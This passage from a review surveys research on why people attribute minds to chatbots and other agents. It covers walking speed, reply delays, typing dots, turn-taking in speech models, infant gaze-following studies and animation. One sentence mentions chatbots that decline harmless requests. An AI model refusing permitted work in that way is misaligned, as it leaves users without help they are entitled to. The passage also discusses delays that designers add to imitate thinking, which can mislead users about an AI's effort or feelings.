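In the last experiment, only the target's surroundings changed. In a 35-second cartoon, a purple blob oozed down a street and ate a stop sign, a car and a bicycle while people behind it walked a dog, jogged and smoked. Depending on the version, the people moved at the blob's speed, at a third of that speed or at 3.3 times that speed. The 94 students, who each saw one version, attributed the most mind to the blob when the people moved at its speed. The length of the film can't explain the difference, because the blob did the same things for the same length of time in every version. But the effect was small, accounting for about 4% of the variation in ratings, and only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

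If the blob result holds up, people judge speed relative to the humans around them, so no fixed speed makes something seem to have a mind. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that this is useful because guessing a creature's intentions helps people deal with it when it moves at their own pace, whereas they can't catch or avoid a much faster one and can easily outmanoeuvre a much slower one. They did not test this explanation.

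### More mind, or a better impression

One of the original researchers later helped to test a rival explanation. In *Timescale Halo*, Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014) suspected that people simply like those who walk at a normal speed. A good general impression of someone raises judgments of their other qualities, even unrelated ones, which is called a "halo effect". Competence and intelligence are flattering qualities, so a halo effect could have raised the earlier ratings.

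Ratings of unflattering mental traits, such as scheming, can separate the two explanations. Scheming takes a mind, just as creativity does. If normal speed makes a walker seem to have more mind, it should raise ratings of both traits. If it makes the walker more likeable, it should raise ratings of creativity and lower ratings of scheming.

Hernandez and colleagues showed the street films to 96 students, whose ratings fit a halo effect. On a scale from 1 to 7, normal-speed walkers averaged 4.59 for positive traits, compared with 4.24 for slow walkers and 4.12 for fast ones. For negative traits, normal-speed walkers averaged 3.92, compared with 4.21 for slow walkers and 4.46 for fast ones. Viewers also seemed to associate specific traits with each speed. They thought the slow walkers were patient but lonely, and the fast ones impatient and irritable.

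This is good evidence that likeability matters, but likeability does not fully explain the original results. How much viewers liked a walker accounted for 63% of the link between unusual speed and negative traits, but only 22% of the link with positive ones. The students also rated how scheming each person was, not whether the person was able to scheme. In a pilot study, 51 students did rate capacities, and their ratings for being conscious hardly changed with speed (5.16 for slow walkers, 5.24 for normal ones and 5.22 for fast ones). Nobody doubts that a pedestrian is conscious, so this is weak evidence about robots or blobs, whose minds are in doubt. Hernandez and colleagues tested only human targets and acknowledge that their explanation may apply only to people.

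The effect may also occur only at extreme speeds. At least one later attempt to reproduce it, using walking speeds within the normal human range, failed. A robot moving at eight times human speed may still seem more like a machine, but there is less reason to think that small differences in pace matter.

### From walking speed to reply speed

Timescale bias is about movement, and it could apply to chatbots only if users have a rough idea of how fast a person would reply. They probably do. A chatbot writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and 200 tokens make about 150 words of English. Someone typing 70 words a minute would need just over two minutes to write that much, not counting time to read the question and think. A chatbot that displays 25 tokens a second writes about 1,100 words a minute, about 16 times as fast.

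By this standard, a chatbot that pauses for 20 seconds before a long answer is still much too fast to be a person. If the bias applied, each extra second of waiting should make the chatbot seem more likely to have a mind, until the wait lasted minutes. But a person could type "Yes, we're open until six" in about four seconds, so a 20-second pause before an answer that short would already be too long.

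Users would also have to compare the chatbot with people. The blob experiment suggests that the standard of comparison depends on the surroundings, which for a chatbot may be other chatbots. Someone who uses chatbots every day could come to see immediate answers as normal.

A pause would also have to count as something the chatbot does. Viewers can see a pedestrian walking the whole time, but a user waiting for a reply sees nothing happen and has to guess whether the chatbot is working on the answer or the connection has failed. Morewedge and colleagues add that timescale bias may not apply to activities that people expect to be slow and reflective, such as meditation. If users interpret a long pause as thinking, they might see more mind in a slow chatbot than in one that replies at human speed. The research on walking therefore can't show whether reply delays make a chatbot seem to have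 more or less of a mind.

### Waiting for a chatbot

The airline Lufthansa once slowed down its chatbot, Mildred, after customers complained that it answered unnaturally fast. In an early study, *Faster is Not Always Better*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2018) found that delays that varied from message to message made a chatbot seem more human, increased social presence and left users more satisfied.

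Other results on reply delays are mixed. Kim, Shams and Kim (2025), in *From Seconds to Sentiments*, cite a 1999 experiment in which people found information more persuasive when it arrived after 5 to 10 seconds than when it arrived almost at once or after 13 to 18 seconds. But in a 2007 experiment, a partner that replied after one second seemed more conscientious and outgoing than one that took ten. Seitz and Bekmeier-Feuerhahn (2023), in *‘Please, Just Make Service Faster’*, argue that humanlike delays can backfire in customer service, because people turn to a chatbot for speed and find a slow one less useful.

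A laboratory experiment with 202 students suggests that the findings conflict partly because people differ in their experience with chatbots. The students asked what they knew was a chatbot for advice on a mobile phone plan. It replied either within 0.4 seconds or after an average of 2.3 seconds. The delay raised social presence by 0.69 points on a scale from 1 to 7 among students who had never used a chatbot, but lowered it by 0.51 points among those who had.

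The two groups rated the delayed chatbot about equally, but experienced users rated the instant one 1.13 points higher than novices did. The researchers explained this difference by saying that novices expected the chatbot to reply like a person in a messaging app, while experienced users expected it to reply like other chatbots. That fits the idea that people judge speed by a local standard. However, the researchers could not assign experience at random, and people who choose to use chatbots may differ from others in more than their expectations.

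The experiment also measured social presence rather than mind attribution. It took place before chatbots based on large language models became common, when about half of a group of students said they had never used a chatbot, so the result for novices applies to far fewer people now.

### Typing indicators

In a messaging app, three animated dots usually mean that the other person is typing. Many chatbots show the same dots, although nobody is typing. Like a voice assistant's pulsing orb, the dots stay in one place rather than moving toward a goal. If they suggest a mind, it is probably because users have learned to associate them with a person.

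*The Chatbot is typing* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2018) tested two typing indicator designs in an online experiment. In preliminary results, graphical indicators increased social presence, but only for novice users. Research on reply delays found the same split by experience. The split makes sense if the indicators work by reminding people of human conversations.

Kim and colleagues showed 214 students a recording of a customer booking a hotel room through a chatbot, which replied instantly, after 5 seconds or after 20 seconds, with or without typing dots. Without dots, satisfaction was 5.67 out of 7 for instant replies and 5.62 after 5 seconds, but only 4.40 after 20 seconds. Dots raised the 20-second score to 5.45 and made no reliable difference to the other two. From their analysis, the researchers suggested that the dots helped by keeping social presence from falling during the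 long wait.

The students were watching someone else's conversation, and they may have been bored by the version with long delays, which took just over three minutes compared with 52 seconds for the instant one. The dots also showed that the chatbot hadn't crashed. A progress bar would have done that without suggesting that anyone was typing, but the experiment didn't include one.

*Wait for It* (Arora, Lodha and Siddharth, 2026) tested an openly mechanical waiting signal alongside humanlike ones. Eighteen people wearing virtual-reality headsets met an animated character called Alex in a café and had to learn facts about his life. A language model produced Alex's answers, which took about two seconds to arrive. During the wait, depending on the session, Alex made a thinking gesture such as tapping his fingers, Alex made a sound such as "hmm", a loading spinner appeared over his head, or nothing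 happened.

Participants rated Alex's animacy at 4.22 out of 5 with gestures, 3.67 with no signal, 3.44 with sounds and 3.39 with the spinner. The gestures scored reliably higher than the sounds and the spinner, but not reliably higher than no signal. Arora and colleagues conclude that spinners make an agent seem less human, but the spinner was reliably worse only than the gestures and may have been no worse than an idle Alex. Their animacy scale ran from "stagnant" to "lively", so tapping his fingers could raise Alex's score without making him seem to be thinking.

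A second experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that the effect of a pause depends on the words that follow it. In this recording, an angry customer complained about unexpected charges. When the chatbot answered without sympathy, the 164 participants were less willing to use it after a long delay (3.25 out of 7) than after none (4.43). When it expressed sympathy, a moderate delay made them more willing to use it. A short wait may seem considerate before "I'm so sorry this happened", but not before a booking reference.

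### Simulated hesitation and editing

A chatbot can also imitate a person while it writes. In *Beyond Words*, Zhou and Hu (2024) built one that could pause between words, make and correct typing errors, and replace words with synonyms. Participants chatted about their hobbies with three versions, named Blue, Green and Red. Blue wrote without interruption, Green paused, and Red paused and edited its text. All three used the same language model.

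The results were suggestive at best, because only 11 of the 20 people recruited provided usable data and none of the differences in their ratings was statistically significant. Red averaged 2.9 out of 5 for human-likeness, Blue 2.5 and Green 1.7. Six people liked Red best, three Blue and two Green.

If Green's low score is more than chance, hesitation alone may have looked like a fault. An edit, by contrast, looks as if the writer has reread the sentence and found something wrong with it, although this software picked the words to change at random. One participant said that Red seemed to be imitating human behaviour and found this "creepy", so users can also notice the trick.

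Participants also did not know whether they were chatting with a person or a program. Zhou and Hu called each version a "partner" and made people wait 5 to 15 seconds to be connected, as if someone had to become available. Typing errors may well help people decide that a stranger is human, but a user who knows that the partner is software does not have to decide whether it is human.

Many comments were about the chatbots' words rather than their typing. People complained that Green repeated what they had said and forgot what they had just discussed, partly because Zhou and Hu limited the length of replies and reset the model between messages. With so few participants, one bad conversation could easily have affected a version's score more than its typing did.

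### Explaining the wait

Designers can try explaining a chatbot's pauses so that users don't have to guess what they mean. In *Explaining the Wait*, Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass (2024) wrote five explanations of a chatbot's reply time, picked the one that ten people rated highest and tested it on 194 others. The explanation made the chatbot seem more transparent and trustworthy when it replied instantly, but had no effect when longer answers took longer to arrive. Perhaps people could already explain a delay that grew with the length of the answer, and were more puzzled by an instant reply.

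Many current chatbots display a version of their "thinking" before they answer. Participants in *Watching AI Think* (2026) who saw such displays commonly took the thinking time as a sign of effort. When the chatbot offered expertise, they described a fairly mechanical system working to produce a good suggestion. When it offered emotional support, they felt that it was pausing to think about them and understand what they needed.

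Of all the findings on delay, this comes closest to mind attribution, because "it is trying to understand me" is a claim about a mental state. But these participants also saw a display that called the wait "thinking", so we can't tell from their remarks whether a silent pause of the same length would have given them the same impression. They may also have been describing a passing impression rather than a considered belief.

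### Two, nine or twenty seconds

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a silent pause before a chatbot's replies. The participants were 240 US adults who used AI assistants at least once a month. Each did three short tasks with help from GPT-4o, which was then the default model in the free version of ChatGPT. Some did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and others did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who was thinking of changing careers.

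The researchers varied only the time to first token, the wait between sending a message and seeing the first piece of the reply. Each participant had a wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds throughout. A pulsing cursor showed that a reply was coming, without any label such as "thinking". The text then appeared at 25 tokens a second for everyone.

At that rate, a 200-token reply takes 200 / 25 = 8 seconds to appear once it has started, so the whole reply is on the screen after 10, 17 or 28 seconds. In general, a reply of *n* tokens is complete after *L* + *n* / 25 seconds, where *L* is the time to first token.

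| Length of reply | First token after 2 s | First token after 9 s | First token after 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 4 s | 11 s | 22 s |
| 200 tokens | 10 s | 17 s | 28 s |
| 800 tokens | 34 s | 41 s | 52 s |

The initial wait is ten times as long in the slowest condition as in the fastest, but a 200-token reply takes only 2.8 times as long to finish, and an 800-token reply about 1.5 times as long. Most people would notice the initial wait more, because adults read roughly four words a second and this text appears at about 19 words a second, so someone who starts reading at once never catches up.

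Participants rated the replies on seven qualities from 1 to 7, and the delay affected only thoughtfulness and usefulness. Thoughtfulness averaged 5.76 with a 2-second wait, reliably lower than the 6.09 with 9 seconds and 6.11 with 20 seconds. Usefulness averaged 6.19 with 2 seconds and 6.44 with 9 seconds, which was the only reliable difference in usefulness. According to the abstract, replies also seemed less useful after 2 seconds than after 20, but that difference was not reliable.

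These effects are small, about a third of a point or less. Testing seven ratings also gives seven chances of a false positive, and a strict correction for this would lower the threshold for statistical significance from 0.05 to about 0.007. The thoughtfulness result just meets that threshold (p = 0.007), but the usefulness result does not (p = 0.028). The delay had no reliable effect on trust, clarity, relevance, apparent understanding of the task or whether the replies met expectations. It also did not change how many messages people sent.

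Tan and colleagues measured perceived quality, not whether people attributed a mind to the software. They assessed thoughtfulness by asking whether the responses "were thoughtful and took the nuances of the task into account". A person can agree with that statement without believing that the software had any thoughts.

The proportion of participants who noticed a delay rose from 27% with 2 seconds to 66% with 9 seconds and 82% with 20 seconds. When the 140 people who noticed it described how it had affected them, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was "thinking" or "processing". About 45% said that it had made little or no difference, 14% suspected a technical problem, and 7% described frustration or a similar negative effect.

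That 31% counts "thinking" together with "processing", an ordinary word for what computers do, so it doesn't measure how many people saw a mind. The researchers quote one participant who assumed that the AI was providing a lot of information and so needed a little time to generate it, which the same person could have said about a machine they didn't think had a mind.

Participants rated replies about equally thoughtful after 9 and 20 seconds. Timescale bias doesn't clearly predict this. Even 20 seconds is far too fast for a person to write a long reply, so under that bias the ratings should have kept rising. Tan and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, that people assume good work takes effort and effort takes time, at least until the wait is long enough to look like a fault. This explanation doesn't require the chatbot to seem human.

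Regular users liked a delay less in the experiment with 202 students, but here they rated slower replies more highly. One possible reason is that the students were rating social presence, not thoughtfulness. Expectations may also have changed. A chatbot for phone plans had no obvious reason to take longer over an answer, but many AI assistants now offer a slower mode for harder questions, so people who have used one have good reason to think a longer wait can mean a better answer.

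The experiment would only need separate ratings of agency and experience to test mind attribution. If delay works only by suggesting effort, it might raise agency ratings slightly without changing experience ratings. Both could rise with an emotionally supportive chatbot.

### Delays from computation and delays for effect

Some of the delay before a chatbot replies is unavoidable. A language model has to process the user's message before it can produce a first token, and this takes longer for a long document than for a short question. Some models also generate many tokens of intermediate reasoning before the visible answer. In these cases a longer wait does mean more computation, and often a better answer. But a busy server or a poor connection can also delay a reply, regardless of how much computation it took.

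Designers can also delay a reply that is ready. In an experiment by Tan and colleagues, the server held back GPT-4o's text until 2, 9 or 20 seconds had passed. Participants could not have known this from the screen, because a pulsing cursor looks the same whatever the reason for the wait. The researchers cite the term "performative deliberation" for timing that imitates mental effort. Whether designers should be allowed to use such timing is a separate question from whether it works.

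What a user can infer from a slow reply depends on whether the delay comes from computation or was added by a designer. Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a death in the family, and the reply takes 20 seconds. The user may conclude that the chatbot did more work than usual, and that it was moved or was searching for the right words. If the model spent those seconds generating intermediate reasoning, it did do more work, but the wait isn't evidence that it was moved or searching for words. If a designer added the 20 seconds, the wait isn't evidence for either conclusion.

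## Responsiveness: acting in step with the user

Apart from their timing, a chatbot's replies may make it seem to have a mind because they depend on what the user has just typed. Psychologists call this kind of dependence on another party's behaviour contingency. It was also present in the game in which players steered a disc away from a "wolf", since the wolf changed course when the player did. Chatbots also reproduce this cue very well, because they have to respond to what people type to be useful.

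### What makes a response contingent

A response has to do more than come soon after an action. A lamp that flashes every half second will flash within a second of anything a person does, but it would have flashed anyway. Comparing two probabilities removes such coincidences:

contingency in time = P(response | action) − P(response | no action)

Both probabilities refer to a short window, such as one second. For the lamp, both are 1, so the difference is 0. For a piano, a note follows almost every key press and never sounds without one, so the difference is close to 1.

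Some things respond to people without seeming to have minds. Beier and Carey (2013), in *Contingency Is Not Enough*, give the examples of pianos and mirrors, which respond to people but are not agents. It may therefore also matter whether a response depends on what the person said or did, not just when, and whether it is related to that action without being fully predictable from it.

| | Responds in time | Response depends on content | Response is predictable |
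|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, once the room cools enough | Barely, since it only switches on or off | Yes |
| Echo | Yes, after a fixed delay | Yes, it repeats the words | Yes |
| Conversation partner | Usually, after a varying gap | Yes, it depends on the meaning | Only partly |
| Text chatbot | Yes, after every message | Yes, it depends on the meaning | Only partly |

An echo depends completely on what was said, but it still seems mindless because it adds nothing. A text chatbot writes like a conversation partner, but its timing is closer to a piano's, since most chatbots answer every message and otherwise stay silent. A friend sometimes ignores a message or sends one unprompted.

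### Objects that answer infants

Towards the end of their first year, infants start to look where an adult has turned to look. Researchers have used this habit, called gaze following, to find out what infants treat as an agent, since there is little point in following the "gaze" of something that can't see.

Movellan and Watson (2002), in *The Development of Gaze Following as a Bayesian Systems Identification Problem*, describe an experiment they ran in 1986 with 28 infants, about ten months old on average, and a robot head that had abstract patterns instead of a face. For half the infants, the robot responded to their sounds and sudden movements with lights, sounds and turns of its head. The robot couldn't detect these behaviours itself, so Movellan watched each infant and signalled to the robot with a joystick. The other infants were yoked controls. Each saw the robot replay the timing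 of a session with an infant in the first group, so its behaviour was just as lively but did not depend on what the infant watching it did.

After three and a half minutes, the infants with the responsive robot were producing about 10 sounds or sudden movements a minute, compared with about 2 in the other group. One laughed and "conversed" so loudly that a staff member came in to see what was wrong. Some infants seemed to be testing the robot, making a sound, getting a response, watching in silence for about ten seconds and then trying again. When the robot later turned to one side, infants who had met the responsive version looked the same way on 32% of trials, compared with 18% for the others. But they also looked at the boxes on either side of the robot about twice as often overall, which could account for some of the difference.

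Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998), in *Whose gaze will infants follow*, dealt with that problem by subtracting looks in the wrong direction from looks in the right direction. They tested 83 twelve-month-olds, most of whom faced a dog-sized lump of brown fake fur, either with eyes, a nose and ears or with no face. In the contingent conditions, the lump beeped when the infant made a sound and flashed a light when the infant moved. In the others, it replayed the beeps and flashes from another infant's session. The responsive lump reacted within a second to 90% of what infants did, while the replayed one appeared to react to 14%, by coincidence. Taking that 14% as the chance rate, the responsive lump's contingency in time was about 0.90 − 0.14 = 0.76.

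After a minute the lump beeped and turned 45 degrees. Infants followed the faceless lump if it had responded to them, looking an average of 1.35 more times in the direction it turned than away from it. They did not follow the faceless lump if it had not responded to them (−0.46). They also followed an unresponsive lump with a face (1.18). A responsive lump with a face scored 1.54, which was not reliably higher than a lump with only one of these features. A responsive adult stranger scored 1.62, which was not reliably higher than the responsive lump with a face.

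Before each session, an assistant greeted the lump while the infant watched. The contingent lump turned to the assistant and beeped back, but the other stayed silent and still. Infants in the second group had therefore also seen the lump fail to respond to an adult, which may have contributed to their lack of interest.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that infants followed the lump because they took it for a being with intentions, though they say the results do not settle the matter. In a companion experiment, adults used mental language about the lump in the same three conditions in which infants followed it. One adult said, "Maybe it wanted me to talk to it." When the lump had neither a face nor contingent behaviour, most adults described a brown thing that made noise and turned.

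Movellan and Watson prefer the explanation that infants may sort things by how they respond, and treat a new thing as they treat others that respond similarly. This explanation does not involve intentions. A group formed this way might include some people, animals and toys but leave out other people. On this view, an infant who babbles at a robot has learned that babbling works on things that respond as the robot does. Adults who say "please" to a chatbot may sometimes be doing much the same.

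### Watching someone else's conversation

People also form opinions of chatbots by watching others use them, and many experiments, including the one with recorded hotel bookings, show participants someone else's conversation. Beier and Carey tested whether contingency has the same effect on an onlooker. In their experiments, infants of 12 or 13 months watched a furry, faceless object beep in reply to an experimenter, who talked to it, clapped his hands at it playfully, or clapped two sticks together with a neutral expression. The beeps came at matching points in all three cases, so their timing was equally contingent on what the experimenter did.

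Infants later followed the object's turns if it had responded to talk or playful hand claps. They did not if it had responded to stick claps, even in a version where the experimenter stared at it throughout. Adults who saw a similar object without the fur showed the same pattern. When asked what had happened, 11 of 19 used mental terms after the conversation, compared with 2 of 17 after the stick claps. Only 6 of 20 did so when the experimenter chatted to an object that never answered, so his friendliness alone does not explain the result.

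For an onlooker, then, the exchange has to look social. The experiments don't show which part of the experimenter's behaviour made it look that way, because the stick-clapping version removed both the warmth and the familiar game. The adults presumably all knew they were looking at a machine, so they may have been joining in a pretence rather than automatically seeing it as an agent.

This finding limits what the experiments with responsive objects imply about chatbots. Someone who watches a program answer database queries probably doesn't see an agent, even though the program's responses are highly contingent on the queries. A chatbot's contingency takes the form of conversation, which is the form that worked in these experiments, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the words.

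### Unpredictable timing and unruly machines

According to research that Movellan and Watson review, infants from about four months prefer things that respond often but not perfectly. In one experiment, infants of four and five months smiled and babbled most at strangers who were about as responsive as their own mothers. Younger infants may be less particular, since two-month-olds who learned to move a mobile by kicking were smiling and cooing at it within days.

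Chicks with no visual experience already show a preference about the timing of others' movements. In *Spontaneous preference for unpredictability in the temporal contingencies between agents' motion*, Lemaire, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2022) hatched chicks in darkness and let each choose between two videos. In one, a large disc moved off and three small discs gathered round it after a fixed delay, like a brood following a hen. In the other, the discs made the same kinds of movement in a random order. Of 46 chicks, 35 went to the random video first, although the researchers had expected them to prefer the brood-like one.

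Five more experiments, each with 46 new chicks, narrowed down the reason for this preference. It vanished when the videos showed only the large disc or only the small ones, so chicks were responding to the relation between them. It also vanished when the discs moved with the same fixed timing in both videos but gathered together in only one. When the discs gathered in neither video and only the timing differed, 30 of 46 chicks first approached the video with unpredictable timing.

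Lemaire and colleagues suggest, in hindsight, that the brood moved too regularly to look like real animals. But the small discs' timing in the random video did not evidently depend on the large disc, so the experiments do not show that chicks prefer a loose dependence to a strict one. Testing that would require a third video, in which the small discs always follow the large one after a varying delay. The chicks may also have found the brood easy to understand and gone to look at something more puzzling. In at least one study, dogs showed the opposite tendency, treating an object as an agent only if it obeyed every command. Walking towards a screen also does not show that a chick sees a mind there.

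In the experiments described earlier, adults anthropomorphised less predictable agents more. Waytz, Gray and colleagues, in *Causes and consequences of mind perception*, give the example of a car that seems mindless while it obeys the pedals but might seem to have a mind of its own once it lurches forward under braking. They suggest that people who want to regain control turn to intentions and desires because that is how people usually explain something that acts independently. They add that people see more intention behind bad outcomes than good ones, probably because they look harder for a cause when something goes wrong.

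However, unpredictability alone is not enough to make a thing seem to have a mind. The furry lump that replayed another infant's session was unpredictable to the infants, but neither infants nor adults treated it as an agent when it had no face. The car, by contrast, is supposed to respond to its driver and usually does, so each lurch looks like a refusal. If this is right, unpredictability adds most to the impression of a mind when a thing otherwise responds to the person, or when the person is trying to control it.

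A chatbot usually does what users ask, but it may answer the same question differently on two occasions, decline a harmless request or ignore an instruction it followed a minute ago. Research on unpredictability gives some reason to expect that such lapses make it seem more wilful. But they also make it less useful, and people accustomed to faulty software may blame a bug instead.

### Taking turns

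In spoken conversation, contingency consists largely of turn-taking. *Universals and cultural variation in turn taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) compared ten languages, from those of small indigenous communities to major world languages. Speakers of all ten avoided talking over each other and kept the silence between turns short. A typical gap is around 200 milliseconds, which is too short for a listener to begin thinking of an answer only after noticing that the speaker has stopped. Listeners must therefore predict the end of a turn and prepare a reply while the other person is still talking.

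Most voice assistants have instead waited for the user to be silent for a set time, then treated the turn as finished. No threshold can be right for this. Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, used synthetic speech with a typical pause of about 880 milliseconds at the end of a sentence. An assistant that waits only 500 milliseconds would interrupt between two such sentences, while one that waits a second leaves a gap about five times as long as a person would.

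A silence detector also can't recognise a backchannel, a listener's brief signal such as "mhm" that invites the speaker to carry on. For *Everything Counts*, Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) filmed people using ChatGPT's voice mode while they played cards or read the newspaper at home. They concluded that it probably relied on silence, and that it could take "uh huh" for a complete turn and respond to it. Its responses were contingent on sound, whether or not anyone was speaking to it, so users had to allow for the risk that any remark, even one to somebody else in the room, would set it off.

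### Listening and speaking at the same time

A full-duplex speech model can listen and speak at the same time, so it doesn't need a separate detector to decide whose turn it is. Moshi, which several later systems build on, divides a conversation into 80-millisecond frames. In each frame it takes in the user's audio and produces its own, which may be silence. It learns when speech is likely to come next the same way it learns what to say, from recorded or synthetic conversations.

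In *DuplexSLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a model that makes some of these decisions explicit. It can produce a written label alongside its speech every 160 milliseconds. If the user says "You are right" while the model is talking, it labels this as a backchannel and keeps talking. If the user goes on to say "but the project schedule is tight", it labels the remark as an interruption and stops talking. If the user hesitates halfway through a thought, it keeps listening. The developers trained it to do this on about 36,000 hours of pauses, interruptions and backchannels.

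Benchmark results show that the decisions are still difficult. *Context Spanning* (Go, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for four systems on the Full-Duplex-Bench test. PersonaPlex and the paper's own model are both derived from Moshi, and Gemini Live 2.5 is an older version of Google's voice assistant.

| | PersonaPlex | Moshi | Gemini Live 2.5 | Go and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
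| Takes the turn when the user has finished | 99% | 94% | 66% | 90% |
| Takes the turn when the user has only paused | 66% | 98% | 31% | 82% |
| Takes the turn when it should only backchannel | 33% | 100% | 9% | 78% |
| Average delay before taking a turn | 0.07 s | 0.27 s | 1.30 s | 0.06 s |

The first two rows allow a rough version of the subtraction used for the lamp and the piano. The percentage for pauses comes from recordings of natural conversation. Subtracting it from the percentage for finished turns gives 33 points for PersonaPlex, 35 for Gemini, 8 for Go and colleagues' model and −4 for Moshi. Moshi nearly always took the turn when the speaker had finished, but it nearly always took it during pauses too, much as the lamp always flashed. The two tests used different clips, so small differences mean little.

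Gemini reached its 35 points by tending to stay silent, but it also failed to answer a third of finished turns and was slow to answer the rest. Go and colleagues trained their model to produce more backchannels, and it produced about nine a minute, compared with one and a half for PersonaPlex. But it also took the turn in most of the clips where a backchannel would have been enough. In a later version of the benchmark, which asks systems to carry out tasks with software tools, their model had an interruption rate of 74%, compared with 14% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and 19% for the newer Gemini Live 3.1.

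### Responding to what the user means

A person may also interrupt because of what the speaker has said. Peng and colleagues wrote 40 short monologues on everyday topics and changed one sentence in each. The new sentence might ask the listener a question, state something false or mention something dangerous the speaker was about to do. The monologue then continued with almost no pauses, and the researchers recorded whether each model started speaking within four seconds.

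PersonaPlex spoke after 10% of neutral sentences, 34% of direct questions, 7% of false statements and 16% of dangerous plans. When a neutral sentence was followed by 1.5 seconds of silence, it spoke 83% of the time. Moshi reacted less to questions, dangerous plans and silence, but it too spoke more often after questions than after false statements or dangerous plans. Asking the models in advance to interrupt if the speaker said something wrong or unsafe made very little difference.

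The researchers then gave both models ten seconds of silence in which to reply. Most replies to direct questions were relevant. But according to the AI model that judged the answers, only 14% to 15% of the replies to a false statement challenged it, and only 4% to 7% of the replies to a dangerous plan contained a warning. These models therefore respond to silence and to direct questions, but only weakly to the meaning of what the user says. Many text chatbots would spot the false statement, though they can't interrupt the user.

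All of these benchmarks score what a system does. They don't measure whether users felt it was listening or had a mind. A model with a perfect score might impress people no more than one that waits for silence before speaking, and a model that interrupts might seem rude, a judgment that itself implies a mind. Rudaz and colleagues cite a few experiments on people's impressions. In one, a robot that used gaze as well as speech to take turns seemed more cooperative and communicative than one that used speech alone. In another, how an agent handled interruptions changed people's view of its personality. Neither result separates mind attribution from a generally better or worse impression.

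### An avatar that nods on a timer

Backchannels are the easiest part of turn-taking to add to a chatbot, because they don't require it to say anything new. Gedeus, Good and colleagues (2026), in *TANDE*, tested them on 36 people aged 18 to 25. Each participant had three conversations with a female animated character, one about a stressful or upsetting event from the distant past, one about an event from the past week and one about an event expected in the near future. Conversations averaged seven and a half minutes. GPT-4o-mini wrote the character's replies from the transcript and a webcam-based estimate of the participant's emotion. Participants pressed a button to start speaking and again to finish.

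The character behaved differently in each conversation. In the control version, it stood still while it listened. In another, it nodded while it listened and gestured while it spoke. In the third, it also said "mhm". The researchers varied the order of the versions and topics so that neither would bias the comparison.

A timer triggered the character's nods and "mhm"s, regardless of what the participant was saying. Gedeus and colleagues had found that young adults in a large set of recorded conversations produced about 8.16 backchannels per minute of the other person's speech, or one every 7.35 seconds. The researchers varied each interval at random by up to 35%, so the signals came about 4.8 to 9.9 seconds apart. The first came sooner, after 2.5 to 5 seconds. The timer ran only while the software detected speech or had detected it within the previous 1.4 seconds.

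After each conversation, participants rated their rapport with the character, its empathy and their own engagement. The version had no significant effect on rapport (p = 0.56), empathy (p = 0.49) or engagement (p = 0.26). The motionless version had slightly higher average ratings for rapport and engagement. For all three versions, women rated rapport and empathy higher than men did.

Fourteen participants liked the nodding version best, 12 the motionless one and 8 the one that also said "mhm", while 2 noticed no difference. Twenty-five described the nodding favourably. Thirteen appreciated the sound, but 15 had mixed or negative views of it. One felt "constantly getting cut off", and another said the "mhm" was as loud as the character's ordinary speech, whereas a person would murmur it.

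One participant was pleased that the character "nodded during key emotional moments as I spoke". A timer triggered the nods about every seven seconds, without any information about emotional moments. Some nods were bound to coincide with such moments, and the participant apparently noticed those and disregarded the rest, so people can evidently mistake timed nods for responses to what they are saying.

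### Reading the null result

This experiment does not show that contingency is unimportant, because it did not vary how closely the chatbot's responses depended on what the participant said. The nods and sounds depended only on whether the participant was talking, and all three versions gave spoken replies that depended closely on what the participant had said. Gedeus and colleagues suggest that these replies may have produced most of the rapport and empathy, leaving little for a nod to add. That is plausible, but they did not test it, since no version gave poor or irrelevant replies.

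The averages may also hide effects that cancel out. If "mhm" makes a character seem attentive to some people and artificial to others, the average rating can stay the same while most individual ratings change. The participants' comments suggest that this happened with "mhm". The explanation is less convincing for nodding, because most people liked it and it still didn't raise the ratings.

The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the versions were equally good. The researchers calculated that they needed 22 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size they expected, and they tested 36. But they based the expected size on a pilot study of only ten people, so it may have been inaccurate, and a smaller effect could have gone undetected. The results are evidence against a large average benefit from nodding at a human rate, at least in short conversations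 with a character that already replies sympathetically.

The questionnaires also did not measure perceived mind directly. Empathy is the closest measure, since someone who rates the character as empathetic may be attributing to it an ability to understand feelings. Rapport and engagement are less direct, since a participant could find the "mhm" disturbing because it suggested that something was listening.

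Earlier research cited by Gedeus and colleagues found that a character's nods and similar feedback could improve rapport when they followed changes in the speaker's voice and movement. This suggests that the timing of a nod matters more than its presence. The yoked control from the infant experiments could test this directly. Each person in one group would talk to a character that nods in response to cues in their own speech, while each person in a second group would see the nods produced by someone else's speech. The number and rhythm of the nods would be the same in both groups. If responsiveness makes a character seem to have a mind, the first group should rate it higher on understanding and feeling, not just report enjoying the conversation more.

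## Faces, eyes and expressive movement

A chatbot that appears as an animated character can nod while the user talks, look at something before reaching for it, hesitate, slump after a failure or return a smile. Animators used such movements to make drawings seem to think long before anyone tested the movements on robots or chatbots.

### How animators make a drawing seem to think

In the 1930s, animators at the Walt Disney Studio studied live models and film of real movement, and named the techniques that worked. Two of the animators, Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston, described these techniques in their 1981 book *The Illusion of Life*. *Principles of Traditional Animation Applied to 3D Computer Animation* (Lasseter, 1987) explained them to people starting to animate with computers, using examples from *Luxo Jr.*, Pixar's short film about two desk lamps. Four of the techniques matter most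 for making a character seem to have a mind.

Anticipation is preparation for an action. Someone about to kick a ball first pulls the foot back, and a character about to grab something first stares at it and raises its arms. According to Lasseter, this may not explain why the character wants the thing, but it leaves no doubt about what the character will do next. The eyes usually move before the head. How much earlier they move depends on the decision, so a character that wants the cheese in a mousetrap looks at it for a while before snatching it.

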